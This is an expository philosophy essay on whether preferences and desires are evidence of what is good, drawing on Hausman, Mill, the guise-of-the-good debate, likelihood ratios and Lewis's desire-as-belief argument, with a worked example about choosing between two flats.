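# Preferences as evidence of what is better, and when they fail to track value

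## What it means for a preference to be evidence

When somebody prefers or chooses one thing over another, people often conclude that it is better. Economists use purchases as a guide to what benefits consumers, and a visitor to an unfamiliar town picks the restaurant with the queue. Philosophers of ethics and of economics have long argued about when this inference is sound. The argument is partly about what makes an option better and partly about how anyone could find out.

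A man views two flats, A and B, at the same rent, and signs for A. His sister concludes that A was the better flat for him. She may mean that his preferring A is all that makes it better for him. Or she may mean that his choice is evidence of advantages she has not seen, since he has viewed both flats and knows how he lives. But perhaps she should not have concluded anything, because he saw A last, when he was tired, and would have signed for whichever flat came last. His choice is consistent with all three readings, so we need some definitions to tell them apart.

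### Preferences and choices

A preference is a person's attitude that ranks one option above another, all things considered unless the context names a narrower respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from impersonal claims of the form "X is better than Y" because a preference always belongs to some agent. A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. A preference that an observer ascribes to someone based on their choices is a revealed preference, and one ascribed based on what they say or how they rate the options is an expressed preference. Someone who chooses A but says they liked B more has a revealed preference for A and an expressed preference for B, and neither label settles what their attitude actually is.

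Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, has given the fullest account of that attitude. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2023) defines preferences by the four words of its title. Preferences are evaluations in the thin sense that they are rankings that influence choices. They are subjective because they rank the alternatives as the person understands them, so a new belief about a flat can change its place in the ranking. They are comparative, unlike wants and wishes. They are total because everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through the preference. If the man takes A partly because he promised to live near his mother, the promise is already part of why he prefers A.

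Hausman contrasts a total ranking of alternatives with a partial one, such as a woman's ranking by her own enjoyment alone or by the benefit to her uncle. He allows that a total ranking may rest on whim or ignorance and may collapse once its owner thinks harder, so having a preference does not guarantee that it is well considered. A preference also need not concern the person's own good. One of Hausman's examples is Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans regain a majority in the Senate while rightly believing that the result will make no difference to her interests, or even that a Democratic majority would serve them better. Preferring something therefore neither entails nor follows from believing that it is better for oneself. This makes preferences harder to use as evidence, because the more considerations a ranking takes in, the less directly it bears on any one of them.

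Hausman also warns against treating preferences as if they were about simple objects. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on what he had for dinner, whether he is dieting, and how likely the second scoop is to drip on his suit. Economists' formal theory assumes that people can rank any two alternatives consistently in every context, which Hausman regards as an idealisation that no actual person meets. An observer who learns that a man preferred flat A last spring, when he worked in an office, should therefore hesitate to assume he still prefers it this spring, when he works at home.

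A rival tradition follows the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice and drop all reference to mental states. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) distinguishes the research programme that grew out of this proposal from two philosophical theses that are also called revealed preference theory. The epistemological thesis is that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The ontological thesis is that preferences, as economists speak of them, are only concise descriptions of patterns in choice, so saying that someone prefers A to B just means that she would choose A in certain circumstances where B is available.

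The standard objection to the ontological thesis is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In a case that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because he believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will predict his next meal badly. Hausman makes the same point with an example borrowed from Francesco Guala, in which two diners make the same choice but have opposite preferences. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli because he wrongly thinks Vesuvio is closed.

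Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the behavioural reading can survive if economists make a small concession and describe the options as the agent sees them. Tony then counts as choosing from a set that does not contain Pizza Vesuvio, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks it. Hausman answers that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, so an onlooker can no longer observe what either of them has chosen. This continuing dispute matters a good deal for how economists understand their models. It matters less for the question of evidence, because both sides now accept that an observer has to know something about a person's beliefs before she can say how he ranked the options.

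What people say they prefer needs interpreting, just as their choices do. Hausman remarks that even to infer what Amy believes from what she says, one must assume that she aims to tell the truth, which is an assumption about what she wants.

Some philosophers tie preference more closely to value than Hausman does. *Judgementalism about normative decision theory* (Thoma 2019) examines the decision theorist Richard Bradley's view that preferences are all-things-considered judgments of relative desirability. On his account, a person who is deliberating tries to work out which option is in fact desirable, not just which one she wants. Thoma prefers a looser notion, on which one can ascribe a preference to an agent who has made no such judgment, provided the preference matches what is desirable in light of her other attitudes. If Bradley is right, a preference is something like an opinion about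 the options, and it can be correct or incorrect. But a preference need not be an opinion to be evidence, just as a limp is evidence of an injury without being a judgment.

### Two claims about preference and value

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and an option is "better for someone" if it gives them higher welfare. "Better overall" means better when everyone's interests and any other values are included. Flat A may be better for the man but worse overall if his taking it displaces a family who needed it more.

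Theories of what welfare consists in fall into three families (Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). According to mental state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have certain experiences, such as pleasure or happiness. Preference satisfaction theorists hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. Objective list theorists hold that people are well off to the extent that they have certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not they prefer or enjoy them.

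The constitutive claim is that, under suitable conditions, an option is better because someone prefers it. Preference satisfaction theories apply this claim to welfare. The evidential claim is more modest, holding only that a preference for an option is a fallible sign that the option is better. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (Hausman 2012) rejects the constitutive claim, even for informed and rational preferences, and disagrees with economists who treat one policy as better for a person than another if and only if the person would choose it. Its companion chapter, *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (Hausman 2012), argues that economists can do without that doctrine, since satisfying preferences may be evidence of welfare whatever welfare turns out to be. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson 2009) had already proposed that welfare economics needs only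 an evidential connection, which holds where people pursue their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

Suppose a hypnotist gives the man a preference for flat B overnight. On the simplest version of the constitutive claim, B is now the better flat for him. On the evidential claim, the hypnotist hasn't changed the merits of either flat, but has made the man's preference unreliable as evidence of them. A more careful defender of the constitutive claim will say that hypnosis violates the "suitable conditions", but must then explain what those conditions are.

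The man may also enjoy living in B more because he now prefers it. On a mental state theory, his preference would then have helped cause B to be better for him. This causal role differs from both constitution and evidence, but is easy to mistake for constitution. Fumagalli explicitly says that preference satisfaction theories do not depend on any feeling of satisfaction. A preference counts as satisfied when the preferred state of affairs occurs, even if the person feels nothing.

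Some reasons for giving people what they prefer depend on neither claim. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch mentions the idea that a democratic government ought to enact the will of the people. A minister can act on this idea without believing that the people have chosen well.

The constitutive claim calls for evidence as much as the evidential claim does, even though it holds that the preference itself determines what is better. An observer usually has only a choice or a remark to go on, and the cases of Sam and Tony show how much a choice can differ from the preference behind it. Even someone who thinks that welfare consists in satisfying whatever preferences people happen to have must infer those preferences from behaviour and guesses about belief.

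Most defenders of the constitutive claim must make a second inference, because they do not think that every preference counts. Fumagalli distinguishes theories that appeal to actual, informed, and ideal preferences. An informed preference is one that a person holds, or would hold, with accurate relevant information and adequate thought. An ideal preference is one that a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive powers. We cannot observe either kind directly from a choice such as signing a lease. Fumagalli describes a method for reconstructing them, due to the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as unambiguously superior to another if and only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If the choice varies with features of the setting that do not affect welfare, such as the order in which a renter views properties,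 they treat the comparison as indeterminate unless the analyst can show that some of the choices were mistakes.

So both parties can agree that the man chose wrongly, but they disagree about what his mistake was. Someone who holds the constitutive claim about informed preferences thinks he failed to choose as he would have if he had known more. Someone who holds only the evidential claim thinks he failed to choose the flat that is better for him, and treats what he would have chosen with more knowledge as further evidence of which flat that was. On both views his actual choice is evidence, so nearly everyone in the debate has to ask how strong that evidence is.

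### How much a preference shows

To measure the strength of a preference as evidence, one compares two probabilities. The first is the probability that the person would prefer A if A is the better option. The second is the probability that he would prefer A all the same if B is the better option. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = P(prefers A, if A is better) ÷ P(prefers A, if B is better)

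Learning of the preference multiplies the odds that A is better by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the sister knows nothing about the flats, so she starts with even odds, and that exact ties do not occur. Suppose also that her brother would prefer A with probability 0.8 if A is better for him, and with probability 0.4 if B is. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so learning that he prefers A raises her odds that A is better from even to 2 to 1, and the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. In a hundred such decisions, A is better in fifty, and he prefers it in forty of those. B is better in the other fifty, and he prefers A in twenty of those. He therefore prefers A in sixty decisions, and A is better in forty of them.

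Now suppose that he acts on impulse and prefers A with probability 0.8 whichever flat is better. The ratio is then 1. In the hundred imagined decisions, he prefers A forty times when A is better and forty times when B is, so learning that he prefers A should not change his sister's view of which flat is better. His preference may be just as strong and sincere as before, but it no longer depends on the facts about the flats.

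The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the general rule that evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if the evidence is more probable on the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. Because only the ratio matters, an unusual preference can be as informative as a common one. If an odd basement flat appeals to 8 per cent of the people it would suit and 4 per cent of the people it would not, the ratio is again 2.

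The rule also implies that a preference that runs against a person's known weakness is stronger evidence than one that runs with it. The brother in the first example has a weakness for flats like A. He prefers A with probability 0.8 if A is better and 0.4 if B is, so he prefers B with probability 0.2 if A is better and 0.6 if B is. Had he come home wanting B, the ratio in favour of B would have been 3 and the probability that B was better would have been 3/4.

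The sister will often not know whether he considered the matter (0.8 and 0.4) or acted on impulse (0.8 and 0.8). If she thinks the two equally likely, and has no reason to connect his mood with the merits of the flats, the probabilities average out at 0.8 and 0.6. The ratio falls to 4/3, and the probability that A is better falls to 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If she later hears that he slept on the decision, the probability returns to 2/3, although she has learned nothing new about either flat.

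A preference can fail to support the preferred option in two ways. It may be no evidence at all, as with the impulse, where the ratio is 1, or it may be evidence against the option, where the ratio is below 1. Suppose the letting agent has sent the man two floor plans with the labels swapped. He might now prefer A with probability 0.3 if A suits him better and 0.6 if B does. The ratio is 1/2, so an observer who knows about the swap and learns that he prefers A should lower her probability that A is better from 1/2 to 1/3. She can learn as much from him as from a man with accurate plans, provided she treats his preference for A as evidence for B. An observer who doesn't know about the swap will think the ratio is 2, and she will be worse off than if she had ignored his preference.

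A preference can also be real evidence that other evidence outweighs. If a surveyor has found damp in flat A, the sister might start with odds of 1 to 9 that A is better. Her brother's considered preference for A, with its likelihood ratio of 2, raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. She should still think he has probably chosen the worse flat, but it would be a mistake to call his preference worthless for that reason.

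Statisticians have long drawn this distinction. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), an essay criticizing the rule, quotes an example from Richard Royall, one of its main defenders, in which someone draws one card from a pack and gets the ace of diamonds. That result is 52 times as probable if every card is an ace of diamonds as it is if the pack is normal, yet hardly anyone would conclude that it was a trick pack. Royall says the evidence is strong, but not strong enough to overcome what people already believed. If the prior probability of a trick pack is one in a million, a ratio of 52 raises it to about one in 19,000.

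Critics object that, whatever card is drawn, the rule favours the hypothesis that the pack was rigged to produce that card. This objection is weaker when the hypotheses are stated before the evidence comes in, as "A is better for him" and "B is better for him" can be before he chooses, and stronger when a friend hears of the choice and then constructs values that would explain it.

The 0.8 and the 0.4 are stipulations, not measurements of real people, though they are useful for working out how preferences combine and what can go wrong with them. Likelihoodists, who want to weigh evidence using only objective probabilities, accept a likelihood only when the hypothesis itself fixes how probable the evidence is. The hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is 0.65 fixes the probability of heads, but the hypothesis that the chance is more than 0.65 does not. "Flat A is better for him" is like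 the second hypothesis, because how probable it makes his preference depends on how much better A is, how visible its advantages are in a twenty-minute viewing, and what he is like.

### Independent witnesses and screening off

If two friends also view the flats and prefer A, each with a ratio of 2, and all three judge independently, the ratios multiply. The odds that A is better for the man become 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9. If the two friends merely repeat what he told them, the sister still hears three people favour A, but the odds stay at 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3.

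*Experts* (Goldman 2001) raises the same difficulty. Alvin Goldman asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether she should count how many others side with each. He doubts that she should, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower who is certain to agree with the guru is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right, so the likelihood ratio of the follower's agreement is 1. Goldman's other example is a rumour, which gains no credibility from more sources if they all heard it from the first.

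Copying can be partial. Suppose one friend repeats the man's view half the time and otherwise judges for herself, preferring A with the usual probability of 0.8 if A is better and 0.4 if B is. Given that he prefers A, she will prefer it too with probability 0.9 if A is better and 0.7 if B is, a likelihood ratio of 9/7. Their two preferences together bring the probability that A is better to 72 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if she had judged independently.

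Preferences are independent, in the exact sense used here, if learning one person's preference does not change the probability of another's once we hold fixed which flat is better. Good judges can be independent and still tend to agree, because they are all responding to the same flats. People who have never met can fail this test, for instance if they all read the same flattering advertisement. A single person who returns to flat A on three successive days and likes it each time also fails it, since whatever misled him on Monday is likely to still be there on Wednesday.

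The guru is an example of what philosophers call screening off. A fact screens off a preference when the preference adds no further evidence once one knows the fact. Suppose that the man's friend has not seen either flat and prefers A for him solely because a surveyor's report favours it. Her preference gives someone who has not read the report exactly as much evidence as the report would, but it adds nothing for someone who has read it, because she would have preferred A given that report whichever flat was actually better. If she had also visited the flats and noticed something that the surveyor missed, the report would screen off only part of her preference.

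The ratio can be 1 for both the friend and the man who acted on impulse, but his impulse was uninformative to everyone, while her preference is uninformative only to people who already have the report. How much evidence a preference provides therefore depends on what the observer already knows.

Screening off is a problem for Hausman's use of the evidential claim. He supports his reliance on people's choices with platitudes about welfare, such as that enjoyment contributes to it and illness diminishes it. Hersch points out that where a platitude already settles which option is better for people, officials don't need to find out what they choose. Hersch thinks a more charitable reading is that officials use the platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as whether to make school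 uniforms from cotton or polyester. If choices are useful evidence anywhere, they are useful in cases like this.

### The calibration problem

The arithmetic so far has assumed that we know how reliable the man's preferences are. We can test a barometer's reliability by comparing its readings with the weather. To test whether the man's preferences deserve a ratio of 2, his sister would need a series of decisions in which she knew by some other means which option was better for him, so that she could count how often he had preferred it. The calibration problem is that people tend to lack this independent knowledge when they turn to preferences as evidence.

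Goldman's novice is in a similar position, and Goldman lists some resources available to her, including the experts' track records. Some of what an expert says lies outside her specialism, and the novice may be able to check it, either at the time or later. Preferences about flats allow a similar check. Within a month the man will know whether the street is as quiet as he thought, and a friend with a poor record of predicting noise deserves less trust about the next street. But this only checks the friend's beliefs about noise. A month in the flat won't show in the same way how much quiet matters to the man's welfare compared with a shorter journey to work.

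Hersch raises this problem for Hausman's evidential claim, which was attractive because officials could use it without first deciding which theory of welfare is true. Without a theory, Hersch argues, they have no standard for telling whether people are competent judges of their own welfare. Hausman concedes that an economist who treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people must have some notion of what is good for them, but he thinks the platitudes supply it. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson have not yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough, or to be the best evidence there is.

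Platitudes may be enough to justify some trust in preferences, but they also justify trust in other evidence. Hersch's main objection is that surveys of life satisfaction, or records of how people feel from moment to moment, can pass the same test, and that the measures sometimes disagree. He cites a study of colonoscopy patients by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients' preferences barely correlated with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but correlated substantially (0.67) with an average of the worst pain and the pain at the end. If the right measure is the total of the pain at each moment, a patient who prefers a longer procedure with a gentler ending is mistaken, but if the patient's preference is right, the total leaves something out. Deciding between them requires knowing how pain at different moments affects welfare, which is a question for the kind of theory that the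 evidential claim was meant to make unnecessary.

The difficulty remains if we move to the constitutive claim. Fumagalli attributes to critics such as Robert Sugden the objection that notions like "complete information" are normative, and that different methods of reconstructing a person's informed preferences give different results. He thinks defenders of informed preferences can answer this objection, because what counts as enough information can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. But they still have to say which method gets the right answer in a given case, and to do that they need some idea of what the right answer is.

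It is usually easier to discredit a particular preference than to say how far to trust a sound one. The man's sister would need much more knowledge than she has to show that his preference deserves a ratio of 2 rather than 1.2. But to show that it deserves a ratio of about 1, she only needs to find out what produced it and see that the same cause would have operated whichever flat was better. She can know, without any theory of welfare, that he simply took the last flat of the day and that the order of the viewings had nothing to do with the merits of the flats.

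## Whether wanting something is a way of seeing that it is good

To trust the man's preference for a flat, his sister needs some reason to expect that people tend to want what is good. Many philosophers have looked for that reason in the nature of wanting. They think that wanting something is a state rather like seeing, in which it seems to the person that the thing would be good.

### Mill's argument

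Most discussions start from John Stuart Mill's argument in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness, and nothing else, is desirable for its own sake. Mill admits that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense, any more than they can prove the first premises of factual knowledge. But in factual matters we can appeal to our senses, and he asks which faculty could play the same part for ends. His answer is desire, and he argues as follows.

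1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it.
2. Likewise, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
3. Each person desires his or her own happiness.
4. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone together.
5. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the parts of happiness.
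6. So happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake.

The fifth claim looks false, since people also want virtue and money. Mill replies that people first want these as means to pleasure, then come to want them for their own sake because they associate them with pleasure. Money is worth no more in itself than a heap of pebbles, but a miser is happy to have it and unhappy to lose it, so having it has become part of his happiness. Mill also holds that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, and he expects honest self-observation to confirm this.

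Critics from F. H. Bradley and G. E. Moore onwards have attacked Mill's step from what people desire to what is desirable. Atkinson (1957) describes the usual charge that Mill deduces a value judgment, that something is worthy of desire, from the fact that people desire it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) explains the complaint by comparing "desirable" with "visible". "Visible" means capable of being seen, so anything people see is visible. But Mill needs "desirable" to mean worth desiring, not just capable of being desired, and people desire things that aren't worth desiring, such as cigarettes and revenge.

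The probability of seeing an invisible object is zero, so a single sighting proves that an object is visible. But people sometimes desire worthless things, so a desire can at most raise the probability that its object is worth desiring.

That weaker claim may be all that Mill meant. He uses the word "proof" for sights and sounds but "evidence" for desirability, although a few lines later he says that he has given all the proof the case allows. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, reconstructs the argument from two premises. If we desire something, it appears desirable to us, and how things appear is normally defeasible evidence of how they are, meaning that further information can overturn it. So desiring something gives us defeasible evidence that it is desirable. Orsi builds on Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility* (2001), which compares desiring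 a thing with seeing it as red.

Orsi finds Mill's comparison of "desirable" with "visible" awkward, because a thing people see can appear red to them, but it is odd to say that it appears visible. Orsi suggests that what people see appears real to them. On this reading, Mill argues from seeming real to being real, and from seeming desirable to being desirable.

Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, reads Mill quite differently and thinks the argument is deductively valid. On his reading, "desirable" means "desired" at the end of a chain of justification. If so, the argument doesn't support the evidential claim, because a desire at the end of such a chain could not be mistaken.

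Orsi concedes that his reconstruction doesn't support Mill's claim that desire is the *sole* evidence. If nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, he asks, could there be no other evidence that it is undesirable? But Mill needs desire to be the sole evidence. If something else could also show that a thing is good, then people desiring only happiness would not show that only happiness is good.

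### Desires as appearances

Orsi's first premise is a version of an old doctrine called the guise of the good, that whatever we desire appears good to us in some way. Several recent philosophers have developed it into a theory of desire. Dennis Stampe, in *The Authority of Desire* (1987), compared desire with perception, in that drinking seems good to a thirsty person much as a tomato seems red to someone looking at it. Graham Oddie, in *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), calls desires experiences of value and treats them as data for a theory of what is valuable. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), holds that to desire something is to conceive of it as good from a particular perspective, and that the person still has to judge which of these appearances to accept.

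The comparison is attractive because people are entitled to trust perception by default. Someone who sees a red wall may believe that it is red without first proving that her eyes are reliable. She has to reconsider only if she learns something that counts against the belief, such as that the decorator painted the wall white, or that the lamp in the room is red. The red lamp takes away her reason for thinking that the wall is red, though it doesn't show that the wall is some other colour. Similarly, the man may trust his liking for flat A until a surveyor finds damp there, or he learns that the agent was baking bread when he visited.

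This entitlement covers desires more easily than preferences. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* distinguishes a person's overall preference from her pro tanto desires, each of which responds to something attractive in an option. She can want a beer for the taste and also want not to have one, so she can work. Both desires may present her with something good. But her preference for the beer shows that the beer is better only if the strengths of the two desires roughly match the amounts of good, which is a much stronger assumption. Someone could see correctly that each of two flats has its merits and still be badly wrong about which has more. Mill seems to have felt this difficulty, since he compares two pleasures by consulting people who have tried both.

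The entitlement also doesn't pass automatically to anyone else. Flat A appears good to the man, but his sister observes only that he wants it, so she still faces the calibration problem.

### Wanting what one sees no good in

If people can want something that doesn't appear good to them, then wanting it doesn't always give them even this default entitlement. David Velleman argues in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that they can. A man in despair may lose all interest in doing himself good, and may want to do something because it is bad. Velleman accepts that a desire presents its object as something to bring about, but thinks this is different from presenting it as good. Kieran Setiya argues in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007) that someone can act for a reason without regarding it as a good reason, so we can explain what moved him without supposing that he saw any good in what he did.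 In a 1993 essay, Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on every radio he comes across. The man doesn't do it to hear music or the news, or as a means to anything else.

Defenders of the guise of the good can reply that the despairing man does see something good in ruining himself, perhaps the satisfaction of defiance. Sometimes this will be true. But if they find an apparent good in every case just because the person was drawn to the object, then "it appears good to him" means only "he is drawn to it". No counterexample could then refute the doctrine, but it would give us no reason to treat people's attraction to something as evidence that it is good.

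It is more promising to deny that these urges are desires in the full sense. Orsi does this for a case from Mill's notes, in which people looking over a precipice feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off. Mill attributed the impulse to a "fixed idea", one so vivid that it can lead a person to act even though they dread the result. Orsi argues that a fixed idea does not produce an actual desire and that the person remains averse to the fall throughout. He gives a secondary status to desires that persist from habit after their objects have stopped giving any pleasure. Mill wrote that the result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good".

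This seems a reasonable way to restrict the doctrine, but it makes choices harder to use as evidence. An observer must first find out whether a choice came from the right kind of desire, which is difficult because a habitual purchase looks just like a considered one.

Cravings are a weaker objection than they first seem to the idea that wanting something is a way of seeing it as good. Baker (2014), in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, points out that people go on desiring things after judging them worthless, and that akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment, is real. An ex-smoker who still wanted a cigarette would be contradicting herself if a desire were a judgment that its object is good. But if a desire is an appearance, it can persist against her judgment, just as two equal lines can still look unequal, because of the arrowheads at their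 ends, after she has measured them. Baker nevertheless argues that a theory in the tradition of David Hume explains desire better than the comparison with perception does.

However, people rarely act on the illusion that two lines are unequal, while the ex-smoker may well buy the cigarettes. Someone who took her purchase as evidence that smoking was good for her would be trusting an appearance that she herself does not trust.

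### How a want could depend on what is good

Perception also has a known causal link to its objects. Light from the tomato reaches the eye, and that light would have been different if the tomato had been green. Nobody has found a comparable process by which the goodness of flat A causes a man to want it. Besides, people mostly want things that have not happened yet, and the goodness of a future event cannot cause a desire today.

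A defender can answer that goodness can affect desire indirectly. The man has lived on both quiet and noisy streets, and he slept better on the quiet ones. If those nights shaped what he wants now, then his desire for a quiet flat depends indirectly on what was good for him.

There is scientific evidence for a process of roughly this kind. Psychologists call the pleasant or unpleasant side of feelings "valence". In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) argues that valence represents adaptive value, or how much things of a certain kind help or harm survival and reproduction. Natural selection has given some things a value from the start, including food when one is hungry, damage to the body, and signs of admiration or contempt from other people. Other things acquire a value through learning. Someone about to eat an apple expects a certain amount of pleasure. If the apple gives her more than she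 expected, an error signal raises the value her brain stores for apples, and if less, the signal lowers it.

According to Carruthers, a person who imagines several alternatives generally chooses the one with the highest overall valence, provided it doesn't conflict with goals she already has. So valence may provide the comparison that separate desires don't. He likens valence to our sense of approximate number. People and many other animals can sense that one group is larger than another without counting or having any concept of number, and Carruthers thinks they can feel that one thing is better than another in a similarly unreflective way.

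Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward, Carruthers's main opponents, think valence is a kind of command to have more or less of the experience itself. If they are right, a pleasant feeling does not present anything as good. Carruthers replies that the brain networks for valence mostly lie outside the regions that start and control movement. He adds that a gruesome accident holds people's attention even though they find it horrible, which is hard to explain if their horror is a command to have less of the experience.

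This dispute has limited bearing on whether wanting something is evidence that it is good, because a mental state can be evidence of something it doesn't describe. The command "Fetch an umbrella!" describes nothing, but it is a good sign of rain if the speaker has just looked out of the window. Valence is likewise evidence of value if it varies with value, and Carruthers makes a strong case that it varies with adaptive value.

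But the process can go wrong. A person who wakes up vomiting after eating chicken salad may be unable to face chicken for weeks, and her aversion will be just as strong if a virus made her sick. Beliefs also alter valence. Carruthers cites evidence that wine tastes better to people who expect it to taste good. If a guest enjoys a wine mainly because a critic praised it, her preference adds little evidence that the wine is good beyond the praise itself, even though she sincerely reports what she tasted.

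### Why a desire is not a belief about goodness

One could avoid the comparison with perception by identifying a desire with a belief that its object is good. To want something strongly would then be to feel confident that it is good. David Lewis, in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, set out to refute a thesis of this kind. Lewis was defending the view, which he took from Hume, that desires alone move us and beliefs only guide us in satisfying them. His opponents held that a belief about what would be good necessarily brings a desire with it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, give the thesis that Lewis attributed to these opponents as an equation, which in the notation used here is:

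V(A) = P(Å)

V(A) is how strongly a rational person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Å, which Lewis reads as "A-halo", is the claim that A is good, and P(Å) is how probable the person thinks that claim is.

Lewis's *Desire as Belief II* (1996) gives a simpler version of his refutation. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) shows that this version needs Invariance, the extra assumption that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Given Invariance, the argument takes four steps.

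1. According to the equation, V(A) equals P(Å).
2. The equation must still hold after the person learns that A is true, when the desirability of A will equal P(Å | A), the probability that A is good given that A is true.
3. By Invariance the desirability of A is the same before and after, so P(Å) must equal P(Å | A).
4. But a rational person can learn something that makes these two probabilities differ.

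Let A be the claim that the man gets the flat he has applied for. He thinks there is an even chance that he will get it and an even chance that getting it would be good, and he regards the two questions as unconnected. A reliable friend then tells him that he will get the flat, or that getting it would be good, or both. Her news rules out one of the four possibilities, that neither is true, and leaves the other three equally likely.

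| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the flat, and getting it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He gets the flat, and getting it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He does not get the flat, but getting it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He does not get the flat, and getting it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that getting the flat is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability that it is good given that he gets it is still 1/2, because the news did not change the relative probabilities of the first two rows. His desire would therefore need a strength of both 2/3 and 1/2 at once. He was not irrational to believe his friend, so Lewis concludes that rationality cannot require people to satisfy the equation.

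Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance. Lewis works within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where the desirability of a claim is something like how welcome the news of its truth would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day will not be very excited to hear that she will. As she becomes more certain of a good thing, its desirability in this sense falls towards the neutral value of something she takes for granted. Lewis's argument therefore fails as it stands.

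But Stefánsson and Bradley think the equation is false anyway, for a simpler reason. Suppose that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard, and you are 90 per cent sure it would be good to save Ann. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, so the equation implies that the probability that it would be good to save both is about 180 per cent. The equation treats goodness as all or nothing, so it can represent one option as better than another only by making it more likely to be good. Thoma raises a related problem for Bradley's view that preferences are judgments: a person may be equally confident in all her evaluative judgments even though she ranks some options far above others. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggested that Lewis's opponents could escape by adopting causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would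 bring about. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that the case of Ann and Bob defeats this version too.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed the better thesis that a rational person desires things to an extent equal to their expected goodness. An option's expected goodness is the average of the amounts of good it might do, weighted by their probabilities. If saving Ann has a 90 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and otherwise does none, its expected goodness is 9. Saving both can then have an expected goodness of 18 without implying an impossible probability.

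The friend's news about the flat is not a problem either. In Jeffrey's theory, the expected goodness of getting the flat depends only on the possibilities in which the man gets it, and the news ruled out only a possibility in which he doesn't. Broome thinks that followers and opponents of Hume can both accept his thesis, because it requires desires to match expected goodness but doesn't make them a kind of belief.

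If Broome is right, the strength of a desire combines how good the person thinks something might be with how likely she thinks it is to be that good. An observer who knows only how much someone wants a thing therefore cannot tell whether she is nearly certain of a moderate benefit or sees a small chance of an enormous one.

### Why preferences might track value

Broome's thesis links a rational person's desires to her own beliefs about goodness, which might all be false. So it doesn't settle whether people's desires tend to match what is actually good. That depends partly on what makes things good.

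Realists hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. They can agree with Oddie that value itself helps cause our experiences of it, or say more cautiously that people learn to want features that are in fact good. Hájek and Pettit quote Oddie as saying that Lewis's result, if sound, would come as close to refuting realism about value as any argument could. Oddie did not think it was sound, and Broome's thesis removes much of the threat in any case, because a realist can accept that rational desires match the expected amount of objective goodness.

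Subjectivists hold that what is good depends on people's attitudes. They can easily explain why preferences and value go together, but have more trouble explaining how a preference could be wrong. If whatever the man wants now were good for him, he could not want the wrong thing. Stefánsson and Bradley describe a more careful position, that a rational person desires something to the extent that she believes it will satisfy her considered desires. They add that people often desire things they know will not satisfy them. For such a subjectivist, the likelihood ratio of the man's preference for flat A depends on how often thinking it over changes his mind.

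Subjectivists can also answer Lewis's argument in their own way. Hájek and Pettit point out that if "good" refers partly to the speaker's present state of mind, then Å may stand for a different claim after the friend's news than before, so the two probabilities need not conflict. Lewis thought this answer too easy, because nothing would then make Å the claim that A is *objectively* good, but a subjectivist can reply that she never meant Å to be that claim.

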